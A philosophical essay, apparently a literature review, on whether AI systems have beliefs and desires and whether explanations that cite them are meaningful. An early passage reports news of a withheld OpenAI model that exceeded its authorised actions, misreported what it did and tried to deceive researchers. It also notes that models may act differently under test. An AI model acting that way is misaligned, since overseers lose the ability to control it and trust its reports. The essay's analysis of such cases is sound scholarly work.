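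Zerilli admits that the desires in his account are trivial. A chess program works towards winning, and a thermostat brings the room back to its set temperature after someone opens a window. The only goal of a network that has learned from past cases is to give the kind of answer it learned to give.

Zerilli thinks that even a trivial goal contributes something to the explanation. Suppose a parole officer believes that a prisoner is very likely to reoffend, but has a secret connection with him and stands to gain from his release. We can't predict the officer's recommendation from his beliefs about risk, because his aim is not the one his job gives him. Zerilli says we can always assume that machine-learning systems will act on their beliefs about risk, since they have no ulterior motives. He uses the same idea to defend his standard of accuracy, arguing that explanations of a network should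 be at least as reliable as people's explanations of themselves, partly because the network is not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives.

This remains plausible for the networks he was writing about. A parole tool that outputs a risk score makes no claims about itself that could mislead anyone. But organisations now also use language models to carry out long tasks and report on what they have done, and it is no longer safe to assume good faith for these models. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not quite meet its bar for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on keeping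 to what it was authorised to do and one on reporting the actions it had taken. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

A model that goes beyond its task is more like the corrupt parole officer than the parole tool. Knowing what it believes about the task is not enough to predict its behaviour, because it may be pursuing something else. This partly helps Zerilli's case, because desires are no longer trivial in such a system and an explanation that cites them is informative. But the explanation is also harder to check, especially when the system itself gives it.

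"Deceive" may be too strong a word for what the tests found. Calling a false report deceptive already explains it by a mental state, the aim of making somebody believe something untrue. Training that rewarded reports of success could produce false reports without that aim. But Zerilli cannot easily make this objection. On his view, we may say that a model wants to mislead us if treating it that way predicts its reports better than treating it as careless, and nothing more has to be true of the model.

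Zerilli could still appeal to the comparison with people. Human officials sometimes lie about their reasons, and we catch some of them by comparing what they say with what they decide. We can do the same with models, but a model might behave differently when tested, just as a corrupt officer may follow the rules while an inspector is in the room. If deception is possible, the conditions under which the predictions were tested matter, and a good test record is weaker evidence than Zerilli assumed.

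### When deeper explanations are needed

Zerilli says only that belief-and-desire explanations are often enough. Engineers who want to repair or improve a system need to know how it works, and so does anyone who finds that such an explanation predicts the system's behavior badly. He also thinks, more tentatively, that we should expect deeper explanations of very simple systems, whose outputs hardly amount to decisions.

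His most important exception concerns true explanations that nobody can evaluate. A system trained on hospital records might find that pneumonia patients with asthma tend to recover. We could say that it believes asthmatics are at low risk, and this might predict its recommendations perfectly. But a doctor who sent asthmatic patients home on that basis could do great harm, because they probably tend to recover only because hospitals treat them more aggressively. The doctor therefore needs to know why the belief fits the records, as well as what the belief is. Medical knowledge supplies the answer here, but in other cases nobody can explain the correlation, and even a detailed account of the system may not show whether its decision was justified. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss such findings merely because they are counterintuitive.

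### People who live up to their reasons

Peters attacks the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. When people give a reason for a decision, he argues, they commit themselves to it and then tend to act in ways that make it true. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she turned him down for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the following week, her colleagues will probably accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. People learn to avoid such criticism by keeping to the reasons they have given, which makes their explanations more accurate over time. Philosophers call this mindshaping.

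Peters supports his view with experiments that others use to show how little people know about themselves. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly switched the photographs and asked for reasons. Most participants did not notice, and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. Peters points out that when participants saw the same two faces again, they kept choosing the one they had defended. In a related study, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. The resulting change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

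An explanation tool has no comparable effect on the network it describes. If the tool wrongly cites age, the network keeps using ethnicity, and the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. Peters doubts that developers would want to change this, because he thinks forcing the network to follow its simplified explanation would sacrifice the accuracy they chose a complex network for.

Zerilli could make some good replies. Self-regulation doesn't help someone who has already received a decision, as Peters in effect accepts when he says that people cannot alter the past cause of a choice. If the recruiter rejected the applicant because of his ethnicity, her later consistency about experience does not make her explanation to him true. The experiments with photographs strengthen this objection, because the participants came to conform to an explanation that was false when they gave it.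 One can also make an explanation match the decision-maker by correcting the explanation. A network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, so an engineer can find out that age was not the real factor and replace the explanation with a better one.

Peters, however, claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and he acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions. Zerilli wrote that there was "no basis for thinking" that a network's reasons would be less faithful guides than human ones. Mindshaping provides a basis for thinking they would be, at least where colleagues or courts hold people to what they have said.

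The contrast is also less sharp for language models than for the separate explanation tools that Peters discusses. When a language model gives a reason, that reason becomes part of the text it uses to produce its next answers, so the reason can influence them. This is still much less than a recruiter's commitment, which she carries into next week's interviews and which other people can enforce.

### Explanations for the person who signs

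So far the explanations have been for the person affected by the decision. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) discuss explanations for the official who must decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, is choosing candidates for a senior post. He has put April, a Black woman, among his top three, but the company's software ranks her lower and he does not know why. The software may be biased against her, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for his own ranking. Because he cannot compare them with the software's reasons, his decision will be arbitrary whichever ranking he follows.

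This matters for responsibility. Baum and colleagues hold that a person is directly responsible for an action only if she can know what she is doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation that he justifiably trusts, he knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so there may be nobody she can rightly blame.

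Any explanation that revealed the bias would help, but Baum and colleagues prefer reason explanations because they show Herbert where he and the software disagree. The two may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or they may accept the same facts and weigh them differently. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software no longer counts the degree in April's favour, and also counts the bribe against her. Herbert, whom Baum and colleagues imagine as a man of low moral character, also disregards the degree, but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. Herbert would learn from a reason explanation whether the bribe counted against April or only cancelled the value of her degree. He could not learn this from being told only that the software would have recommended her had there been no bribe.

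To apply such explanations to software, Baum and colleagues have to loosen the idea of a reason. They do not require awareness, and they call a piece of information the system's reason if it plays the right role in determining the output. They acknowledge that an opaque model may contain no process resembling reasoning, or one that people cannot access or understand. For such models, they propose building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar cases, roughly as the explanation tool LIME does, and taking the reasons from the simpler model.

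But Baum and colleagues also require the explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation. An explanation from a simpler model may fail this condition, as other post hoc explanations may. If Herbert is told that April would soon leave, when her postcode is what lowered her ranking, he may reject her without thinking he has done anything wrong. Under their condition, he would still not be responsible for discriminating against her. The gap in responsibility would remain, and the false explanation would make it harder to notice.

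### Whether a network has reasons at all

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. He considers two families of views about what a reason explanation is, and concludes that explanations of opaque models are not reason explanations under either.

The first family identifies a person's reasons with states that cause her action or dispose her to it. Graff objects that a person who acts for a reason also takes something to count in favor of her action, and that it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to this normative attitude. For example, a stain on a scanned form may lower an applicant's score without anything treating the stain as a reason to refuse her.

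The objection is most serious for Baum and colleagues, who need the software's reasons to be comparable with Herbert's. They can answer that a stain has only an accidental effect, whereas a well-functioning system responds to facts such as work experience across a wide range of cases. They accept that a system reasons, in a thin sense, if it is disposed to move from certain information to certain recommendations. Graff doubts that such a disposition amounts to taking the information to favour the recommendation, and a thermostat also responds reliably to the facts.

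Zerilli claims only that something plays the same role in interpreting machines that beliefs play in interpreting people, not that machines literally have beliefs. A parole board can judge whether a prisoner's age should have counted without assuming that the network had any attitude towards it. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* takes a similar position on the law. It agrees that legal explanations should give justifying reasons, but denies that only a system with motivations can give them.

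The reply preserves Zerilli's conclusion but weakens the case for his vocabulary of beliefs and desires. If an explanation only has to identify which facts made the difference, so that people can judge those facts themselves, then it is a causal explanation, which is what Graff recommends. Graff also thinks the language of reasons is harmful because it can raise false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much. Someone who hears that the system "took your income to be unstable" may assume that it considered her circumstances as a loan officer would.

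On the second family of views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff concludes that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker took something to matter, and that we must be able to assume the decision-maker has beliefs and concerns we can recognise. A loan officer who cites an unstable income can add that the applicant might miss payments and that she does not want the bank to lose money. If someone asks why the parole network counts being over 21 against a serious offender, the true answer may be that serious offenders over 21 reoffended more often in the old records. That explains how the network came to have the rule, but not why age mattered from the network's own perspective.

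Zerilli could answer by appealing to the parole authority's aims. The authority wants to protect the public, and the network's scores make sense in light of that aim, much as a chess program's moves make sense because its designers wanted it to win. This explains well enough why the authority uses the network, but it is less convincing as an account of the network's own perspective. A parole officer who discovered that her rule about age rested on a clerical error would abandon it, because she cares about who will reoffend. The network would keep applying the rule until somebody retrained it.

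## The argument that belief ascriptions presuppose a human form of life

When an applicant asks why an unstable income matters, a loan officer can keep answering, partly because both of them know what it is to owe money. In 2022 Patrick Byers, who studies how researchers talk about what people know, published a general argument that current AI lacks this kind of common ground. He agrees with de Graaf and Malle that machines should explain their decisions as people do, by citing what they know and believe, but he thinks current AI cannot. A programmer could easily make the bank's system print "I believed your income was unstable", but Byers holds that the sentence would be meaningless.

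### Byers's premises

The argument has five steps:

1. To say that someone knows or believes something is to treat what they did as one instance of a broad disposition, with no fixed list of the behaviour it includes.
2. We are entitled to say it when nothing else could explain what they did.
3. Systems trained by machine learning behave too unpredictably for anyone to be that certain.
4. Current AI does not take part in human forms of life, and so lacks the broad dispositions that talk of knowledge and belief describes.
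5. So when a machine reports a belief to account for its decision, the report is meaningless.

Someone who knows how to drive can park between two vans, brake for a dog, let a bus pull out and do any number of other things. These actions look nothing alike, and they belong together only because a competent driver would do them. Byers thinks belief works the same way, and for his purposes the difference between knowing and believing does not matter. A loan officer who believes that an applicant's income is unstable may refuse a large loan, offer a small one, ask for a guarantor or expect a missed payment in January. Her refusal expresses the belief only if it fits with the rest of this behaviour.

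People say that an alarm clock "knows" to go off at six. Byers calls such ascriptions trivial because the clock can do so little else that we learn from them only when the alarm is set. A person who knows to get up at six, by contrast, may also go to bed early, set a second alarm and ignore a late phone call. Following the philosopher John Searle, Byers adds that we may be talking about the clock's designer. Drivers say their satnav "believes" they are on a different road, but Byers holds that this does not show that satnavs have beliefs, just as Heider and Simmel's film does not show that triangles do.

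A believer has to behave in varied ways that still make sense as expressions of one belief. The alarm clock is perfectly predictable, but it does too little for talk of knowledge to add anything. The trained network does a great deal, but in Byers's view its behaviour is not coherent enough.

### Children who know how to count

The evidence for the first step comes from discourse analysis, the study of what people accomplish with their words. In 2018 Byers, Abdulsalam and Vvedenskiy examined what developmental psychologists do when they write that a child "knows" something. One case was research by Rochel Gelman and her colleagues on whether preschoolers know the principles of counting, for example that each object gets exactly one number word and that the last word gives the total.

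Young children often break these principles when they count for themselves. In 1983 Gelman and Meck therefore asked children aged three to five to watch a puppet count and to say whether it had made a mistake. The children did well, even with rows of objects too long for them to count reliably. Gelman and Meck concluded that the children knew the principles, and that their own mistakes came from the demands of carrying out the count.

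According to Byers and colleagues, saying that a child knows the principles credits her with a broad disposition to count competently. No three-year-old has that disposition in every situation. The researchers maintain the claim by stressing how young the children are and excusing their lapses on that basis.

This supports the first step well. The psychologists treated a few performances as samples of a wider competence, and they felt they owed an explanation where the competence was missing. But it weakens the step about unpredictability, because it shows that lapses do not rule out knowledge if someone can excuse them. A developer could offer the same kind of excuse for a language model, perhaps that it knows the rule but the document was very long.

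Byers could answer that we can excuse children because we know how they fail. Parents know that a three-year-old loses track as the row gets longer, but nobody expects a network that has read a thousand forms correctly to misread one because of a coffee stain. This difference is real, but it may not last, because engineers can study how a network fails. Once they can predict which forms it will misread, they are in much the same position as the parents.

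### How predictable a believer has to be

Byers's evidence shows that people can ascribe knowledge on the ground that nothing else could explain the behaviour. To exclude machines, he needs the stronger claim that people may ascribe it only on that ground. This is hard to believe, because such a strict standard would rule out most of what we say about each other's thoughts. If a guest looks at her watch and gets up, we say she thinks it is late, though she might only be bored. We accept the best explanation and change our minds if she sits down again in the kitchen.

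The weaker standard is whether a belief explains a machine's behaviour better than the alternatives do. Sometimes it clearly does not. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes image classifiers that learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and may then label any snowy scene a wolf. Anyone who had seen only their successes would have said they could recognise wolves. Byers cites similar work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who found images that mean nothing to people but are labelled by networks with high confidence. These findings are good evidence against crediting those networks with knowledge of wolves or anything else in the pictures. They also show that researchers can test the alternatives, for instance with a photograph of a wolf on grass.

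*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a book-length defence of AI cognition, uses the term "performance-existence fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from poor performance alone that a system has no mind. A child may refuse to answer a question because her imaginary friend told her to, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans are mindless because we cannot remember what happened 742 days ago.

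Byers does not quite commit this fallacy, because he objects to behaviour that fits no broad disposition rather than to mistakes. The child with the imaginary friend is being difficult, but her parents understand her behaviour well enough to guess what she will do if they offer the friend a biscuit.

Chalmers handles unreliability more precisely. If a system consistently gives the same answer on some topic, that suggests a belief, which is true if the answer is right and false if it is wrong. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it has no stable belief on that topic. He compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief either way. Unpredictability would then rule out beliefs only on the topics where it occurs. Suppose the bank's system calls the same deposits "unstable" when the form lists them by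 month and "steady" when it lists them by quarter. Then it has no belief about the applicant's income that could explain the refusal, though it may still have one about her address.

This seems a better conclusion from Byers's third step than his own. It keeps his point that a belief must show in more than one performance, without assuming that every trained system fails this test in every domain. He also wrote before the release of ChatGPT, when most networks did a single task. The coherence of language models' answers has to be measured.

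Unpredictability does not discourage people from ascribing mental states. *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* reports that ratings of an agent's unpredictability correlated at 0.65 with ratings of its "social intelligence", a category that included not being mechanical and not acting by predefined rules. This concerns what people attribute, not what they are entitled to attribute, but it suggests distinguishing two senses of "unpredictable". We cannot guess a witty friend's next remark, though it makes sense once we hear it. Byers's argument requires behavior that still makes no sense after it has happened.

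### Wittgenstein's forms of life

Even if nobody could rule out the other explanations, that would normally show only that a machine's report of a belief was unjustified. To conclude that the report was meaningless, Byers needs Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of how words have meaning.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" to an assistant, who brings the right stone. Understanding "slab" means knowing what to do when someone shouts it. Wittgenstein calls such activities language games, and says that speaking a language is part of a form of life. He uses this phrase only a few times and never defines it, but it roughly means the shared ways of living that give words their use. He says that people who share a language agree in their form of life, which is different from agreeing in their opinions.

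One of Wittgenstein's examples fits Byers's argument closely. Shopkeepers weigh cheese to set its price, but this would be pointless if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Similarly, saying what someone believes is useful because a person's behaviour mostly stays consistent in the ways the belief would lead us to expect. If a being's behaviour changed as unpredictably as the cheese, ascribing beliefs to it would serve no purpose.

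The strength of Byers's argument depends on what a machine would have to share with us, and the possible requirements are very different. The machine might have to behave with the same regularities as we do, have similar bodily and social needs, or belong to practices in which people hold one another to account.

Shared behaviour is the easiest requirement for a machine to meet. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) argues that language models "do" language, because they have captured human practices from text, but do not understand it. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that began with no language and developed their own signals while being rewarded for success at a task. It argues that these signals meet Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, since the agents use them regularly, within a coordinated activity and with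 a public standard of correctness. If that is right, the shared behaviour need not be human or come from humans. But a form of life that machines share only with each other would not help a loan applicant, who does not share it.

Demichelis uses Wittgenstein to question the contrast between people and networks. A rule cannot tell us how to apply it, because we would need another rule to apply those instructions, and so on without end. Children learn what a cat is from examples and can never fully state what guides them. In this sense, Demichelis writes, "our use of language is a black box". A network also learns from examples, so our failure to state the rule it follows does not set it apart from us. He rightly refuses to conclude that the machine understands anything, since two processes can be equally hard to put into words and still differ in other ways.

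### Bodies and needs

Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. The idea is that we make sense of what a creature says against a background of what it eats, fears and cares about. A loan officer who rejects an applicant because his income is unstable has paid rent herself, but a bank's AI system that gives the same reason has never needed money. If believing that someone's income is unstable required knowing what it is to live on an income, no current AI system could believe it.

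In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) draws a distinction that bears on whether belief depends on this background. Some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they apply only to states produced by a particular mechanism. Nausea is one, because the word refers to a specific bodily process rather than to just any unpleasant feeling. Mental imagery is another. People with aphantasia report little or no imagery, yet they can solve puzzles about rotated objects that others solve by picturing them. We say that they solve these puzzles without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of imagery.

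"Shallow" concepts depend much less on the mechanism. Shevlin puts belief and desire in this group because, roughly as dispositionalists hold, we ascribe them mainly from long-term patterns of behaviour. He imagines meeting aliens with an advanced civilisation but nothing like our emotions, hunger or pain. We would need new words for much of their psychology, but we could hardly make sense of what they did without some notion of belief, desire and intention.

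The example counts against the view that a believer must share our needs. It gives less support for ascribing beliefs to the bank's system, because the aliens have a civilisation. They presumably have needs of their own, and their beliefs are connected with how they live. To show that belief doesn't require any needs, Shevlin would have to give an example of a believer for whom nothing matters, and such a believer is much harder to imagine clearly.

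Shevlin uses the distinction to assess three views of language models. On the "mindless machines" view, it is false and inappropriate to ascribe mental states to them. People who hold this view often argue that the models only predict the next word. Shevlin replies that we can describe one system at several levels. For example, we can explain how people sense temperature by the firing of nerve cells or by what the sense is for, and neither explanation rules out the other. So describing a model as predicting words does not by itself show that it has no beliefs.

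On the "mere roleplayers" view, a relative of the fictionalism that Datteri describes, ascriptions of mental states are useful but false. The view fits many of the odder things models write. Shevlin mentions a Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody should explain the model's behaviour by citing a real intention to wear those clothes. But an actor who plays an angry man has real intentions that explain the performance. If a language model plays a helpful assistant and has no beliefs or aims at all, it is unclear why treating it as having them helps us predict what it does. One explanation is that the model reproduces patterns from human writing. Shevlin thinks this works for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less well for current ones, which keep a stable character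 while searching the web and taking in new information.

Shevlin therefore leans towards a third view, that language models are "minimal cognitive agents" with something like beliefs and desires and perhaps little else. He treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other states in reasoning. Human beliefs also vary along these dimensions. For example, people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they often draw few of the expected conclusions, such as those about who did it and why. On this approach, a chess program scores low because its "beliefs" concern only the game, and a language model scores higher.

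Shevlin admits that this depends on one's theory of belief, and that language models would not qualify on some theories. But a graded view fits Byers's own account of dispositions. If believing something consists of an open-ended range of behaviour, a system can show more or less of that range. It is then odd to say that reports of belief abruptly become meaningful at some threshold.

### Answering for what one says

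The most demanding requirement is that a believer must belong to a practice of giving and asking for reasons. The philosopher Robert Brandom developed this idea in detail, arguing that to assert something is to undertake a commitment. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains that a speaker who is committed to a claim is responsible for justifying it, and may be entitled to the claim if she has a reason. Some commitments bring others with them. For example, anyone who says that a figure is rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. An entitlement can be weaker. A red sky in the morning gives some reason to predict a storm, but a rising barometer may cancel it.

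People who talk to each other keep track of what each is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. If a loan officer says that an applicant's income is unstable, she commits herself to expecting some difficult months. If the applicant then produces three years of steady accounts, the officer has to find a fault in them or take back the claim. Peters's recruiter similarly had to live up to the reason she had given. For Brandom, though, such commitments also help give a statement its meaning.

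In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies this to language models and finds that only the humans in a conversation keep score. People decide whether the output is correct and answer for it, and its standing depends on what they do with it. Even a model that reported its internal states accurately would not thereby be making commitments, because a commitment is a position in a social practice, and no test of behaviour can show that someone holds such a position. Similarly, a person can know the law perfectly and still not be a judge if nobody has appointed her. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

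The judge comparison also shows a limit of this view. Whether someone is a judge depends on how others treat her, but whether a belief explains a decision does not seem to depend on how others treat the believer. If courts began to punish the bank's system for false statements, this would not change why it had already refused the applicant. A dog can run to the door because it believes its owner is there, although nobody will ever ask it for its reasons. A strict follower of Brandom can deny that dogs have beliefs in the full sense. But then the argument excludes dogs and babies as well as machines, and most people will want some other word for what explains the dog's behaviour.

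Accountability matters more when we judge how much weight to give a system's own statements. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that when a text claims more than its evidence supports, readers may treat the unsupported part as established and reason from it, while the speaker never has to answer for the result. If the bank's system writes that an applicant's income is "clearly unstable" because of two late deposits, another lender may treat the instability as certain. Somebody has to be responsible for that overstatement, and at present only the bank can be.

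The bank may still need to draw on something inside the system to answer the applicant. *Should Care Robots Answer?* accepts that robots do not act on reasons in the way people do, but treats their programmed and learned decision structures as functional equivalents of reasons. These structures guide what the robot does, distinguish between its options, and can form the basis of an explanation. The bank can then answer the applicant, and the system need only have been guided by what the bank cites.

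### Whether a language model can give its word

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot tell people things, which differs from merely letting them find things out. When people assert something in the standard way, they give their word, and the listener comes to know it through their cooperation. Cooperating requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act on it. He argues that present models are incapable of such respect. If so, they cannot speak cooperatively or make assertions.

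Almotahari argues that models are incapable of discursive respect by considering what we would owe them if they had it. In any joint activity, a partner who is shown respect and does not return it takes advantage of the other. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still writing owes it nothing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same respect, and closing the tab would be at least slightly wrong. Since it obviously is not, Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no such respect for us. He suggests that this is because it lacks vulnerability. Disrespect can make a person feel small, and can do real harm if it is intense or persistent, but current models cannot suffer in this way.

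Almotahari's browser tab example may show less than he thinks. Respecting a partner in conversation means taking their goal into account. If a chatbot's only goal in a conversation is to help the user, then a user who leaves once she has her answer does not frustrate that goal. So we might owe the chatbot nothing in this case even if it were fully cooperative. Almotahari would need a case in which leaving does frustrate the chatbot's goal, and people's intuitions about such a case may be less clear.

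His conclusion is also narrower than Byers's. He says it is compatible with language models having all sorts of propositional attitudes, including knowledge of the world, and he allows that we can learn from what they write, perhaps as we learn the time from a reliable clock, which indicates the time but cannot vouch for it. So "I took your income to be unstable" could accurately indicate what the system believed, even if the system cannot vouch for the statement. The applicant would need reasons to think such statements reliable, and the bank, which can give its word, would have to supply them.

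### Arguments from what machines lack

Many arguments against machine belief rest on two premises, that belief requires some feature and that AI systems lack it. Cappelen and Dever call this the "game of lacks" and discuss eight versions. The supposedly missing features are the concept of truth, a connection between words and things, a body, justification, pleasure and displeasure, internal models of the world, meaning that does not derive from people, and wellbeing. One can reply to any version that AI systems have the feature or that belief does not require it.

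Cappelen and Dever argue in the opposite direction. They take it as an observation that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. If understanding requires a certain feature, it follows that ChatGPT has that feature. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

Byers would reject the starting point. He thinks people say "it understood the question" of machines without the usual implications, as with the satnav. Cappelen and Dever argue at length that people mean such remarks literally, so each side starts from something the other denies. Even if people do mean the remarks literally, they can be false. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes the more cautious position that our ordinary practice gives us some reason to ascribe undemanding states such as knowledge, belief and desire to language models, though further evidence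 can override that reason. This is easier to accept because it allows that a particular ascription may turn out to be wrong.

A theory of belief can be too narrow or too generous. *Interrogating artificial agency* makes this point about agency in general. People who judge a system by its architecture tend to exclude unfamiliar designs without showing that they could not work, while those who judge by behaviour tend to find agents everywhere, including among the geometric shapes in Heider and Simmel's film.

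Chalmers's main worry is that an account of belief could be too narrow. If belief were whatever cognitive scientists eventually find in human heads, Martians who argued, planned and changed their minds might turn out to have no beliefs, which he regards as chauvinistic. He doubts that the ordinary word is so restricted, and says that if it is, his generalised sense can be used instead. He thinks there are several concepts close to belief, so some disputes about which systems "really" believe are partly about words. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, using the prefix to set aside the question of whether these are real beliefs.

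Replacing "belief" with "quasi-belief" removes the requirement that a believer be human, but a coherent pattern is still required. A quasi-belief that implies nothing about how the system will treat the next applicant is as empty as the alarm clock's knowledge. Chalmers accepts a requirement of this kind, since he thinks the usual link from belief and desire to action is probably part of what beliefs and desires are. He and Byers therefore both look for a pattern in behaviour, but they disagree about whether it has to be a human one.

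### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a different argument to reach a conclusion close to Byers's. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), they argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Suppose Sita says "a bat is stuck in the window". She may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention settles which. If she means the animal but the thing in the window is a cricket bat, what she said is false, even if everyone around her assumes she meant the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean something else in another language. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and can be about a car in Britain. The speaker need not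 think about any of this, because an implicit intention is enough. Sita has one if her concept of a flying mammal led her to say "bat".

They give several reasons for denying that models have even implicit intentions. The software splits text into tokens that often do not match meaningful words, and gives each token a number that is the same whatever the word means in that sentence. Networks of the same design can process protein sequences or brain scans, and a network has no information about which kind of data it is processing. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. When we read its output, we supply the meaning ourselves, as we would if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence. They call this ersatz meaning, and accept that it can give us true beliefs.

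If this argument is right, it undermines a bank system's reports about itself but not people's explanations of the system. A loan officer who says "the system took the income to be unstable" has intentions, so her sentence has a meaning and may be true. If the system printed "I took your income to be unstable", the words would mean nothing until the applicant read them as English.

One can resist the premise that meaning needs the speaker's intentions by arguing, as Mandelkern and Linzen do, that a word can refer to something because of its history in a community. A student who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to talk about him. Models learn from text in which "Peano" already refers to Peano, so their uses of the name may refer to him too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who discuss this argument, reply that the student must at least intend to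 use the name as others do. If she decided to name her pet aardvark "Peano" and used the name that way, she would no longer be talking about the mathematician. They also ask whom a model would be referring to with a name like "Muhammad", which millions of people share.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack implicit intentions is weaker. A language model starts with the same numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but each layer then adjusts them using the surrounding words, so the animal and the cricket bat can have quite different numbers later in the network. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties systematically match the properties of those things. Researchers can investigate whether a trained network contains such units. Goldstein and Levinstein take this approach in *Does ChatGPT Have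 a Mind?*, where they ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also propose a thought experiment. Imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. If its writings had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so the weights cannot depend on what the words mean. But Hilary Putnam had already told a similar story about people. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance that looks and tastes like water. A person there could be just like one of us inside and still mean something different by "water". If this does not show that our words are meaningless, the thought experiment about models does not show that theirs are. The comparison is imperfect, because people see and drink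 the liquid, while a model trained only on text has contact only with words. The comparison is closer for models that also take in images and act on what they find.

### What experiments could settle

Byers's claim that machine-learned behaviour is too unpredictable is empirical. Researchers could take a belief that someone ascribes to a loan system, ask experienced loan officers what else a person with that belief would do, and check whether the system does the same. The officers should write their list before seeing any results, since almost any behaviour can be made to fit a belief afterwards. If the system did most of what they listed, and its failures followed a pattern that someone could learn, the third step would be false of that system and that belief. His account of how psychologists talk about children's knowledge could also be tested on other researchers and other kinds of knowledge.

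No experiment could show that belief requires a human form of life. Researchers can establish that a system has no body, that nobody holds it to account or that it cannot be harmed (though the last is difficult and partly a moral question), but this would not show that a believer must have a body or be accountable. Nor could an experiment establish Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise that meaning depends on intentions. Wittgenstein asked whether "a machine cannot think" is a statement of experience and answered that it is not. He wrote that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think.

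That still leaves the question of which likenesses matter, and people can give reasons for their answers. One reason is what else a requirement would exclude. Requiring accountability would exclude dogs and babies, and requiring human needs would exclude Shevlin's aliens. Another is what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants an apology for being misjudged needs a person to give it. If she wants to know whether sending her accounts will help, she needs the system to respond to evidence of a steady income in roughly the way a believer would, and it doesn't matter to her whether the system has human needs.

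## Agents built with explicit beliefs and goals

Programmers give some AI systems data to serve as beliefs and goals. Many of these systems follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, a design for software agents that grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention. Bratman stressed that an intention stores the result of earlier deliberation and commits a person to acting on it later. Anyone with access to a BDI agent's software can read what the agent currently "believes" and which plan it has committed to.

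### How the agent selects an action

A BDI agent has a store of beliefs, a set of goals and a library of plans. The beliefs are short statements in a formal notation, such as "available(beer, fridge)". *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that these beliefs record the agent's view of its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. The trigger is an event, such as the arrival of a new goal, and the condition states what the agent must believe before it can use the plan.

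In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, picks an event and finds the plans with a matching trigger. It then discards any plan whose condition its beliefs do not support, commits to one of the rest, which becomes its intention, and carries out the next step.

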